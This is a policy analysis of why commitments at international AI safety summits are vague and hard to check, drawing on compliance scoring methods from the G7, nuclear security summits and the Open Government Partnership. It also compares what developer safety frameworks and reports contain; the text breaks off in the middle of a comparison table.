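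Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) attributes vague commitments to crowding, with too many countries and companies bringing too many agendas. The number of participants alone can't be the cause, because at Seoul the larger group was the one that set dates. Disagreement among governments seems to matter more, and by 2025 the American government's position had moved far from the one it held at Bletchley.

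### What nobody can yet measure

Suppose ministers want to promise action once a model becomes dangerously good at hacking. They need to agree on which ability to measure, then on a test that gives roughly the same result whoever runs it, and then on the score at which the danger becomes severe. If any of these is missing, they can't write the promise precisely and fall back on phrases such as "as appropriate".

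When ministers tried to identify thresholds, what they needed to set them was missing or incomplete. Safety institutes got different scores from the same model, and the experts in the OECD team's survey did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, so a precise number in the Seoul text would have been close to a guess. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* criticizes the French hosts but also describes the techniques for managing AI risk as nascent.

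This explanation doesn't account for most of the gaps in the summit texts, because they have nothing to do with science. A government can name the ministry that will share a dataset, or say how much money it will put into its institute, without a better theory of AI. The governments at New Delhi could likewise have named an operator for the Trusted AI Commons.

If ignorance were the main cause, the texts should also have become more precise as knowledge grew. Instead, they became less precise between Bletchley and Paris, even though Bengio's team published the first full International AI Safety Report and the institutes ran their first joint tests in that period. European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* finds it telling that the declaration had no substantial commitments on safety even though the report had just come out. Negotiators at Paris also dropped the plan to look for thresholds,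 which ignorance doesn't excuse. It might excuse the lack of a specific number if models were improving faster than the tests, leaving negotiators with more knowledge but a smaller share of what they needed to know.

Unsettled science is therefore a good explanation for one important gap and a poor one for the rest.

### Wording that an opponent could use

A signatory may also prefer a promise that nobody can clearly break, because a more specific one could carry legal and competitive risks. A lawyer could cite it in court as evidence of what a careful developer should have done. Investors could complain that the company had misled them about its plans, and a rival could carry on while the signatory held back.

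Guzman (2003) lists the tools that states can use to make an agreement more credible. They can make it a formal treaty, require a process for settling disputes, or set up monitoring, and each of these means a state loses more if it breaks the agreement. The governments at the summits used none of them. At New Delhi they even repeated the word "voluntary" in a text that already had no legal force. The repetition adds almost nothing legally, so somebody presumably wanted protection against critics at home or against the text being used in later negotiations. The anonymous British remark at Paris suggests a similar concern, since a non-binding text can only be "too restrictive" if someone will hold the government to it.

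Companies have more control over their promises than governments do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI developers write their own commitments, define the risks they cover, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them on their own. Google's caveat that its safeguards may depend on what other developers do is the clearest sign that companies worry about rivals.

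Fear of being quoted does not seem to be the main reason summit commitments are vague. Companies have more reason for this fear than governments, because they have investors and can face lawsuits, whereas few courts would hear a case against a government for ignoring a declaration. Yet at Seoul the companies were more precise than the governments, accepting eight detailed paragraphs and a firm deadline. They were precise about paperwork but kept the decisions about thresholds for themselves, so caution seems to affect which parts of a promise are precise more than whether any part is.

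This explanation is the hardest to test because negotiators do not publish the legal advice they get. Most of the evidence is the wording itself, and tired drafters could have written some of it without legal advice.

### A new host each time

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that the summit series has no governing framework, secretariat or coordinating body. Nobody tracks from one summit to the next what signatories have delivered. Switzerland's role as the 2027 host was confirmed only at the New Delhi summit. Hosts so far have had six to twelve months between summits, in which a new team has to choose a theme, invite participants and negotiate a text. That team gets little credit for finishing its predecessor's work.

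The diplomats preparing France's summit were specific about the host's own project, public-interest AI, but in the same weeks were vague about the safety project it had inherited. According to Belfield, Bouverot had called for the summit to launch a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a scheme to pay for computing in poorer countries, and a World AI Organization to set binding standards. The leaked draft announced a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, and Wildeford reports that a related foundation, Current AI, started with $400 million. On safety, the draft did no more than "note" what others had promised earlier.

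The host was enthusiastic about a World AI Organization, but it does not appear in the draft, probably because some governments would have objected to a new body with binding standards.

Two handovers offer a rough test of whether continuity between hosts makes commitments more specific. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit six months after its own, and Seoul produced the most specific texts of the series. India co-chaired Paris before hosting New Delhi, but the New Delhi text has no dates. A shared host therefore seems to help only when it wants to carry the earlier work forward. Turnover between hosts can't explain why the Bletchley Declaration was vague, because that declaration came from the first summit. It better explains why nobody later made the promises more specific.

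Others see the series as more organised. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a shift from ad hoc gatherings to "a more structured, recurring process". The 2025 edition of *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which Snidal co-wrote, credits the regular schedule with some of the early successes but still calls the series an "improvised sequence". Companies did publish frameworks with the Paris date in mind, but a regular summit gives signatories a deadline only if the next host keeps track of what was due.

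### Kept promises and easy promises

Vague promises are easy to keep, so a good record of keeping promises is hard to interpret. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), the classic treatment of this problem, responds to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their international agreements with hardly any enforcement. Those scholars blamed most failures on ambiguous wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and recommended more openness and technical help instead of punishment.

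Downs and colleagues reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done any harm. She counts wrong notes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a neighbouring one that has not. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting wrong notes unless she also accounts for the difficulty of the music.

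States choose which agreements to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. The argument therefore depends on what Downs and colleagues call the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs little enforcement because no state gains much by cheating.

Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, as a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent illustrates. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would do better still by cheating while the other cuts. If one cheats, the other punishes it by going back to high tariffs for a while. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. A cut of 5 percent needs a punishment of two periods, while a cut of more than about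 37 percent can't be sustained even if the punishment lasts forever. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general pattern matters more.

The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is mixed. The first SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at the numbers the two sides already had or were building, and SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. But the later treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles made deep cuts without provisions for punishment. They answer that the collapse of the Soviet system had changed what Moscow would have done anyway. That is less convincing for the intermediate-range treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, four years before the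 Soviet Union broke up.

The record of the AI summits is what Downs and colleagues would predict, although a handful of cases can't prove their theory. Governments kept their promise to meet again in 2024, which required little of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met the Seoul deadline with the help of policies they already had. The companies' most demanding promise was to abandon a model whose risks they could not control, which nobody has the power to enforce. Outside reviewers have since found that four leading developers weakened or dropped related promises to pause.

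The theory also allows for cooperation without enforcement. Safety institutes agreeing on how to count a model's correct answers have a coordination problem, like drivers choosing which side of the road to use, because none of them gains by secretly counting differently. Developers deciding whether to hold back a profitable model are more like the two countries with tariffs, because each gains if the others hold back and it does not. Soft promises should therefore work reasonably well for joint research and badly for restraint, and that is roughly what has happened so far.

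Clearer wording would not solve the enforcement problem, but it would make breaches easier to measure. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s left terms such as "naval base" undefined, which caused trouble, but it set an exact limit of 33,000 tons for certain aircraft carriers. Two American ships came out closer to 36,000 tons, and historians can say by how much they exceeded the limit, which would be impossible if the treaty had only asked countries to "strive" to keep their ships small.

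### The case for vague wording

Diplomats have reasons besides evasion for keeping commitments vague. A vague text is quicker to agree on and restricts governments less, so more of them join. It also leaves room for changes as knowledge improves. Signatories may agree to stricter terms later, once they are used to the idea and have learned what works.

The argument that vague commitments attract more countries is right about the numbers. The New Delhi Declaration has 92 endorsers, while the Council of Europe's treaty had 19 signatories and no ratifications a year and a half after it opened for signature. The New Delhi text was also the first main summit declaration since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed, and Chatham House thinks no global agreement can succeed without them. But both countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, in which governments resolved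 to support research on frontier safety, so wide membership did not require leaving safety out at that time. It may have required this by 2026, because the American position had changed.

Vague commitments are easier to revise, which helps when the facts change quickly. If ministers in 2023 had tied a promise to one model's test score, the number would be useless by now. This supports loose wording about thresholds and test methods, but it does little to justify leaving out a deadline or the ministry responsible. Those do not go out of date in the same way, and a government that needs longer can announce a new deadline.

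There is partial evidence that voluntary promises lead to binding law. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) treats hard and soft law as alternatives, complements and antagonists, so a voluntary text may prepare the way for a law or help a government avoid passing one. Company safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary practice that became law, since they are now a legal duty for large developers in California. The Seoul commitments probably helped make it normal to ask for these frameworks. Wildeford thought in February 2025 that the voluntary promises were working as designed, though he added that France's Mistral had published nothing and that nobody seemed to care.

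The EU's AI Act fits this path less well. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. It therefore can't have started as a voluntary summit commitment. Governments can also loosen binding rules. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, and the Trump administration issued executive actions favouring a voluntary approach, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

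The governments' own promises became more detailed from Bletchley to Seoul, but not in Paris or New Delhi. A supporter of flexible wording could reasonably have expected Paris to continue the trend. Loose wording lets governments improve a promise later, but someone has to raise it again, and no host since Seoul has done that with the thresholds.

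## What makes a commitment possible to check?

Outsiders can check a commitment if its text specifies who will act, what they will do, how much or to what standard, by when, and what evidence will count as completion. A deliverable already has a party, a product and a date. The standard and the evidence matter when people disagree about whether the commitment was met. If the text sets no standard, even Ruritania's test of two obsolete models would count. A government that doesn't have to produce specific evidence can announce that it shared a dataset with an ally and add that the details are secret.

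One way to test whether a text has all five parts is to give it to two people who had no role in negotiating it, along with whatever the signatories have published since. If both reach the same answer about whether a signatory kept its promise, the commitment is checkable, even if they think it was a poor one.

### Rewriting a sentence from Seoul

The Seoul Statement of Intent, by the UK government and ten other signatories, lists ways to cooperate on safety science, including "the exchange or joint creation of evaluations, data sets and associated criteria, where appropriate". It introduces the list with "These steps may include".

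Suppose Britain then sent Canada a set of test questions and the other nine signatories did nothing. One stranger might conclude that the signatories had kept their word, since some exchange took place. The other might reply that nobody had promised anything, and the text would support either reading.

A drafter who wants to fix this can start with the party and the verb:

> Each of us will exchange or jointly create evaluations and data sets.

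Now each signatory can fail individually. Germany and Italy might not sign, because they did not help found the network of safety institutes and might have had no office ready to write or receive a test. The change of verb also matters for publicity. In its press release that day, the UK government (2024) said the agreement had "committed nations to work together" to launch the network, but the statement itself mentions only a "shared ambition" to develop one.

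Next comes the action, because "exchange" could mean a slide presentation at a workshop:

> Each signatory's safety institute will give the other institutes a test of whether an AI model can help someone break into a computer network, with the code to run and score it.

With this wording, the other institutes either have the test or do not. But governments with strong intelligence agencies may refuse to share their best hacking tests, and those governments probably have the tests that others most want. A drafter could keep these governments in the agreement by choosing a less sensitive subject, such as fraud, but the institutes would then learn less about severe risks.

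The drafter then needs to set a standard for the test, because otherwise an institute could send an old public one that everyone already has. The commitment could require at least 40 tasks, none of them public before the summit, and a second institute that has run the test successfully. The second institute's run guards against the kind of scoring differences that the first joint test exposed. Small institutes may drop out, since writing 40 good tasks takes months of skilled work. Others may object that a slow partner could make them miss the target.

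A deadline of 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, would make it possible to check on that day whether each signatory had kept the promise. It would also worry officials who expected an election. Britain and the United States both changed government between the Seoul and Paris summits, and an outgoing minister has little reason to accept a deadline that a rival will have to meet.

Finally, the drafter has to specify what evidence would show that the commitment was met, without requiring the institutes to publish the tasks. Publishing them could help an attacker or let developers train their models on the answers. A public notice that the tasks were transferred would be enough. Some governments might still refuse to issue one, because even naming the subject of a test would reveal what they are worried about.

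The phrase "where appropriate" remains. It protects governments with a real security concern, but it also protects those that simply did not do the work. The drafter can replace it with a duty to announce any refusal. The full text would then read:

> By 31 January 2025, each signatory's safety institute will give the other institutes a test of whether an AI model can help someone break into a computer network. The test will have at least 40 tasks, none of them public before 21 May 2024, and a second institute will have run it successfully. By the same date, the institute that shared the test will publish a notice stating the test's subject, the number of tasks, and the names of the institutes that received it and ran it. An institute that withholds its test for security reasons will announce this instead, and its government will not have kept the promise.

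On 1 February 2025, two people working separately could check eleven websites and agree within an hour on whether the commitment had been met. They might disagree about whether a two-stage task counts as one task or two, but that would rarely change the result.

Fewer governments would have signed the new sentence. The American, British and Singaporean institutes, which ran the first joint test that autumn, seem the most likely to have accepted it. The other eight governments would probably have preferred the original, and a host who insisted on the new one might have had no statement.

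### House gifts and gift baskets

The Nuclear Security Summits avoided this choice by letting governments make different promises. Leaders met four times between 2010 and 2016 to discuss how to keep terrorists from getting the material for a nuclear bomb. Before the first summit, in Washington, President Obama asked them to bring "house gifts", meaning national commitments to action. Kutchesfahani and Davenport (2018) describe the joint communiqués as "more symbolic than substantive" and credit the separate pledges with most of the progress.

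Many of the pledges were about physical things. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, reports that Canada, Chile and Ukraine promised to get rid of their highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and that Mexico promised to convert its research reactor to a fuel that can't be made into a bomb. A year later, Chile had given up its uranium.

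At the second nuclear security summit, in Seoul in 2012, governments added "gift baskets", joint pledges that any participating country could choose to join. Indonesia and several other countries made one on a kit to help states write nuclear security laws, with Indonesia leading. Participants also reported progress on their promises from two years earlier, according to an account of the summit on Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

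Outside groups counted how many pledges governments completed. The Arms Control Association's *Report on Status of NSS Commitments* found that one year after the Washington summit, governments had completed about 60% of their national pledges and made notable progress on another 30%. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012) found that by March 2012 they had completed about 80% of 67 pledges made by 30 leaders. The Council on Foreign Relations (2012) noted that governments did this even though the pledges were voluntary and nobody could enforce them.

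Counts differed even for these fairly concrete pledges. The account in Scoop and an article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation at the time of the Seoul summit both put completion at 90% or more. With 67 pledges, the difference between 80% and 90% is about seven pledges. The groups also disagreed on the number of pledges, with one counting 67 from 30 leaders and another "over 50" from 29 countries. A common form for reporting progress might have settled this, but participants could not agree on one, according to *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* (2012).

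The larger weakness is that each government chose its own pledge. Russia shut down a plutonium reactor in the week of the Washington summit, but closing a reactor takes more than a few days to arrange. Russia must have made the decision much earlier, so the summit influenced the timing at most. Governments could also pledge nothing. Forty-seven countries took part in the process, so by the count of 30 leaders with pledges, about a third of them made no national pledge in 2010.

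A completion rate also leaves out actions that nobody promised. Kelsey Davenport, who co-wrote the 2012 assessment, said that the actions states took on "were never meant to be comprehensive" (Arms Control Association's *New Report Finds NSS Process on Track, But More Work To Do*). A country could therefore keep every pledge and still have poorly secured bomb material at a site its pledges did not mention. A year later, the association and its partner judged the mostly national efforts inadequate and called for an international system, according to the U.S.-Korea Institute at SAIS (2013), which sponsored their report.

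Gift baskets look like the easiest part for the AI summits to copy. Three institutes could sign the strict promise about hacking tests while all eleven governments signed the loose one, and a fourth institute could join when it was ready. The summits already did something close to this with the company commitments, which only some of the companies present accepted. The danger is that the governments and developers with the most to do will make the weakest commitments, so it helps to publish a list of those that made none.

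### Scores from −1 to +1

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has scored the G7's members (seven rich democracies and the EU) since 1996 on whether they keep their leaders' written promises. Many of these promises are vague, so the scorers supply whatever the leaders left out, such as a standard and a list of acceptable evidence, and apply it to every member.

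Tracking compliance starts with deciding which sentences are commitments. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) requires a commitment to be a distinct promise, precise enough to measure, politically binding, about the future, and binding on the members themselves. The wording "intend to" qualifies, but "welcome" and "look forward to" do not. Under these rules, the Seoul signatories' sentence beginning "We intend to coordinate our efforts" has a good chance of counting, while their sentence containing "may include" has very little chance.

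Each member then gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The scorers average the members' scores, then convert the average to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100.

The table shows how this worked for two promises from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, with final scores from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*.

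| Member | Sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | Develop a roadmap for a standards-based market in critical minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | 0 |
| France | +1 | −1 |
| Germany | +1 | −1 |
| Italy | +1 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | −1 |
| United Kingdom | +1 | 0 |
| United States | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +0.75 | −0.38 |
| As a percentage | 88% | 31% |

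For the AI promise, the eight members' scores add up to 6, an average of 0.75. Adding 1 and halving the result gives 0.875, or 88% after rounding. This is higher than the share of members that kept the promise, which was six of eight, or 75%, because the other two earned half marks for partial compliance. If all eight had started work and none had finished, the promise would still have scored 50%.

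The G7 Research Group assessed 20 promises from the Kananaskis summit, and their average score was 80%. The previous four summits scored between 90% and 96%, while the long-run average is 78%, according to *G7 France*. Kananaskis promises on AI, quantum technology and other digital subjects did better than most, scoring 91% by the group's calculation.

These figures are high for promises that nobody can enforce. The Global Governance Program cites a study of Canadian governments elected between 2004 and 2011, which had fulfilled an average of 33% of their campaign pledges after one year and 72% by the end of their terms. The comparison is rough because campaign pledges are meant to take about four years, but G7 leaders are probably not that much more reliable than Canadian parties. Much of the difference arises because the scale gives half marks for unfinished work and is applied to promises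 to "sustain" or "support" something.

The selection of promises may also have raised the 80% figure. The group assessed 20 of the 148 promises made at Kananaskis, and its selection criteria include whether members can comply within a year and whether reliable information exists. These criteria are sensible for volunteers, who needed 671 pages to justify 160 scores. But they favour promises that are easier to keep and to check, so the 80% figure should not be applied to all 148.

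### When activity counts as a result

In a promise about jobs in quantum technology, the leaders said they would support initiatives, exchange best practices and promote workforce policies, for women and for communities left behind by globalization. They didn't say how many people would be trained, so the scorers had to invent a standard. The scorers counted actions, sorting them into "strong" ones, such as funding a national programme, and "weak" ones, such as holding a conference without starting anything new. To score +1, a member had to take at least three strong actions and address both groups and three of four kinds of training.

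To support Canada's +1, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen first cite a grant of CAD 656,053 to improve training and workplaces for women with episodic disabilities. Their description of the project does not mention quantum technology. The grant may do a lot of good, but a reader who saw only the 88% score for this promise would not expect this kind of evidence behind it.

The scorers also had trouble applying one of their own rules. The chapter gives two different sets of conditions for a score of 0. In one, a member needs one strong action or three weak ones and must support two of the four kinds of training. In the other, it needs two strong actions or three weak ones and must support only one kind. A member could get different scores depending on which version the analyst used.

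The roadmap for critical minerals had the opposite problem. In their Critical Minerals Action Plan (2025), the G7 leaders promised a roadmap by the end of the year. The ministers published the G7's *Roadmap to Promote Standards-based Markets for Critical Minerals* (2025) on 31 October, two months early. Yet this promise got the lowest score of all 20. The leaders had also promised to consult groups including unions and Indigenous Peoples, set minimum criteria and study the effects on markets, so the document alone may not have been enough. It may also be hard to give eight members separate credit for one joint document. Either way, anyone who tracks a promise like this should record separately whether the product exists, how good it is and who contributed.

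Self-reporting makes it even easier to count activity that the promise did not cause. The G7's roadmap on AI adoption by small firms (2025) credits Japan with allocating 178 billion yen to AI skills, computing and research, and with passing an AI law in May 2025, the month before the leaders met at Kananaskis. The Toronto scorers gave Japan a 0 on this promise. But their scoring has a similar problem, because a member that had already done everything before the summit can get a +1 as long as it does not reverse course.

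Secrecy causes a different error. The Global Governance Program tells scorers to give a −1 if they search thoroughly and find no evidence, but in its report template it tells them to leave out members without available data. If seven members score +1 and one published nothing, the first rule gives 88% and the second gives 100%. AI safety institutes do some of their work in secret, so one that quietly gave an ally a test for biological weapons would score the same as one that did nothing.

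The Toronto group has tried to correct for easy promises. It now sorts promises by verb, counting "adopt" and "build" as ambitious and "continue" and "develop a roadmap" as unambitious, and halves the scores of the unambitious ones. In the interim results for Kananaskis, members scored 78% on ambitious promises and 35% on the rest, which the Global Governance Program calls perhaps paradoxical. Most of that 43-point gap comes from the halving. Before it, the unambitious promises must have scored about 70%, roughly eight points below the ambitious ones. That estimate also fits the interim average of 75% for all 20 promises.

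Even so, the unambitious promises did slightly worse, which we wouldn't expect if easy promises were raising the average. The most likely reason is that verbs are a poor guide to difficulty. "Promote" counts as ambitious, although a minister can promote investment by giving a speech. A promise's depth, as Downs and colleagues use the term, would be a better measure, but scorers can't determine it from a verb.

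### Coding the promise as well as the result

The Open Government Partnership assesses the quality of a promise separately from its completion. Eight governments, including the United States, Brazil and Indonesia, launched it in 2011 to make governments more transparent and open to public participation. Members write action plans with civil society groups, usually every two years. Researchers from the partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism then review each commitment.

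For years these reviewers rated the specificity of commitments on four levels, from none to high. A commitment rated high if it contained clear, verifiable activities and measurable products, low if a reader had to interpret the words to find something verifiable, and none if it contained nothing measurable. The reviewers rated completion separately, as not started, limited, substantial or complete. Under this system, the original Seoul sentence on exchanging evaluations would rate low on specificity at best, and the rewritten one would rate high even if no one had started the work.

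Using two codes avoids a problem with the Toronto method, in which scorers make a vague promise specific enough to score, but the final percentage doesn't show that they did. With two codes, a reader can see both that a government kept a promise and that the promise required very little. This also gives officials a reason to write better promises. The reviewers have since replaced the four levels with a simpler judgement of whether a commitment is verifiable, which is quicker but doesn't distinguish a slightly vague promise from an empty one.

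The reviewers also used to award a star to exceptional commitments. To earn one, a commitment had to be specific, relevant to open government, potentially transformative and at least substantially complete. Until 2015 a moderate potential effect was enough, so counts of starred commitments from before and after the change are not comparable. Anyone who scores AI summit promises over several years will face the same trade-off between fixing a bad rule and keeping a consistent record.

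A government can do well on completion codes by filling its plan with projects already under way. A finished project may also change nothing, as when a ministry builds a data portal that nobody visits. The reviewers therefore added a question about whether the commitment had made government more open. Answering it takes local knowledge, and careful researchers may disagree, but their disagreement does not affect the record of what the government finished.

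### What governments can promise about research

Much of this carries over to AI safety research, but an institute cannot promise to make a particular discovery by a deadline, such as how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. Mexico could promise to convert a reactor because engineers already knew how to do it. Safety researchers may find that the method they tried does not work, and this can be a valuable result.

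The Global Governance Program distinguishes between instruments, which a government controls directly, and outcomes, which it does not. It ranks a promise that names only an instrument as less ambitious than one that names only an outcome. This ranking is misleading for research, because a promise to discover something is either a guess or too vague to be broken. Governments and developers can more honestly promise what they control, as in these invented examples.

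| What they control | A checkable promise | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An institute will award $5 million in new grants for research on AI deception by 1 June | A public list of grants with dates, amounts and recipients |
| Access | A developer will let a named institute test its next frontier model for 30 days before anyone outside the company can use it | Matching statements from both about the dates |
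| Tests | Two institutes will run the same hacking test on the same model, ten times each, by 1 March | A joint note on the set-up and the range of scores |
| Publication | An institute will publish the results by 1 May, whatever they are | The report, with a list of what it left out and why |

A sum and a date can still leave room for argument, even in funding commitments, which seem the easiest to check. Suppose a government promises to double its institute's yearly budget from $10 million to $20 million over six years, and spends $11.4 million in the first year. That is behind schedule if the budget should rise by the same amount each year, which requires about $11.7 million in the first year, but ahead if it should grow by the same percentage each year, which requires about $11.2 million. The Toronto manual recommends equal yearly shares in one passage and steady percentage growth in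 another. A drafter can prevent the dispute by stating the amount due each year.

The word "new" in the money example also matters. Without it, a minister could announce grants that the institute had already budgeted for. A baseline, such as last year's spending, lets outsiders see whether anything changed.

A promise to give a government access to a model needs the developer's signature, unless the law lets the government demand the model. Developers had not signed the agreement that Sunak announced at Bletchley. The text also has to define the release date. The example uses the first day anyone outside the company can use the model, so a developer could not avoid the deadline by calling the release experimental.

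A commitment to run tests and publish the results needs to cover those results "whatever they are". If an institute promises to show that a safeguard works, it has a reason to stop testing after a good result or withhold a bad one. It can keep a promise to test the safeguard ten times and report the results even if the safeguard fails every time.

All four kinds of promise have the same weakness as the quantum training grants, because an institute can spend the money, run the test and publish the report without anyone learning much. Checking later whether others used the work would reveal some of these cases. An institute cannot promise that others will find its hacking test valuable, but a year after the deadline anyone could ask the other institutes whether they had run it again.

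## What should reports and safety documentation contain?

An institute that promises to publish its test results could keep that promise with eighty pages covering every score and setting, or with a single paragraph to the effect that testing went well. The summit texts have the same problem. At Seoul, companies agreed on an outline of what their safety frameworks should cover, but governments did not specify what they would include when they "report progress". Until the parties agree on contents, outsiders can check little more than whether a document exists.

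### Frameworks, model reports and progress reports

In its safety framework, a developer states what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous, for example if the model could help an amateur make nerve gas. In a model report, also called a model card or system card, the developer describes the tests it ran on one model and the results. In a periodic progress report, it describes what it did about its promises over a year, for example whether it tested every model that its framework covers.

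Readers need the framework, the model reports and the progress report together. The framework shows only what the company intended, but it contains the thresholds that readers need to interpret the scores in a model report. The progress report matters most when a company has not done something. For example, a company that skips the tests on a model may publish no model report for it, and outsiders can easily overlook that the report is missing.

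### What companies already put in their frameworks

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. In the December 2025 version of its comparison, it checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 |
| Rules for updating the framework | 12 |
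| Protection of model files against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for not releasing a model | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company included oversight and updating, which are fairly easy to promise. Fewer included the elements that could delay a product, and the fewest included an intention to test models hard enough to avoid underestimating their capabilities. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds, so nobody could show that one of their models had crossed one.

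METR recorded whether an element was present, but companies can define the same element differently. OpenAI's "high" threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft defines its "high" level using the phrase "a meaningful uplift" without naming a year or a set of tools. This difference matters more as time passes, because a company that compares each new model with whatever is already available may find little extra help every time, even though an amateur with a computer can do far more than in 2021.

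Developers who want a template can use METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is free to copy. It draws mainly on the European rules. The outline of a later version, METR (2025), has sections on readiness for serious incidents and on record keeping, which are not among the nine elements.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The closest thing to a regular progress report for companies came from the G7. Its governments started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that December. They later asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies were following the code. In February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, the OECD launched a questionnaire that organisations answer publicly.

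The first version had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, publishing information about AI systems, internal governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Most were from large companies, but three organisations had fewer than ten employees.

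The answers were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described their practices as a whole, ten also gave details of specific models, and one concentrated on its models. Many questions asked whether an organisation does something, so a company could answer that it has a privacy policy without explaining what the policy does. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones, and few gave figures such as error rates.

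Bogen and colleagues also found that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail, although they had the staff to give more. They linked to their own policy documents instead of answering. A company can edit or delete a linked page, so someone reading the report a year later may not be able to find the original answer.

The OECD does little to check the reports it receives. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff confirm that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for failing to report for over a year or for acting against what it reported, though in the second case someone would first have to discover the discrepancy.

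The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round. In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire. The new version separates companies that build models from those that build applications or only use them, which should make answers easier to compare. By the day after the launch, more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it (OECD, 2026). The list includes OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta.

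None of the seven sections covers summit promises, so a company could answer every question without revealing whether it had published the usage figures it promised at New Delhi.

### Rules in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A separate chapter of the Code (European Commission, 2025) covers the basic documentation that all providers of general-purpose models have to keep.

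Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer's framework must include measurable levels of risk, with at least one that its model has not yet reached. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. It must explain in the model report why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. It must also describe how it ran and scored each test, and attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The developer must normally update the report every six months if the model is among its most capable.

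The developer also has to assess at least once a year whether it followed its own framework, and list any failures and the reasons for them. A progress report needs this information, but the Code does not require the developer to publish the assessment. The developer sends the full framework and model report to the EU's AI Office, and has to publish summaries of them only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

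California's law, SB 53, puts more emphasis on publication. It concerns catastrophic risks, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the day it deploys a new model.

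The statute requires only that a developer describe how it "approaches" using outside assessors, so a developer that seldom uses them might comply by saying so. Brookings describes the law as requiring frameworks to include independent assessments, which is more than the statute requires.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, is more concerned with what happens after release. A model can pass every test and then cause harm in a use that nobody tested. Its *Building Momentum*, written just after the New Delhi summit, calls for standardised monitoring of AI in real use and points to the organisation's earlier recommendations on documenting the effects of foundation models (large models that others build on). At the summit, Partnership on AI also released a report on assurance, the outside checking that gives people a reason to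 believe a developer's claims. Bogen and colleagues similarly suggest that the Hiroshima reports show which parts outsiders have audited, who audited them, when, and what they found.

### Where the lists agree

The table compares METR's elements, the Hiroshima questionnaire and the European and Californian rules. A dash means the item is not among METR's nine elements.

| Item | METR's elements, in 12 frameworks | Hiroshima questionnaire | EU Code | SB 53 | Agreement |
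|---|---|---|---|---|---|
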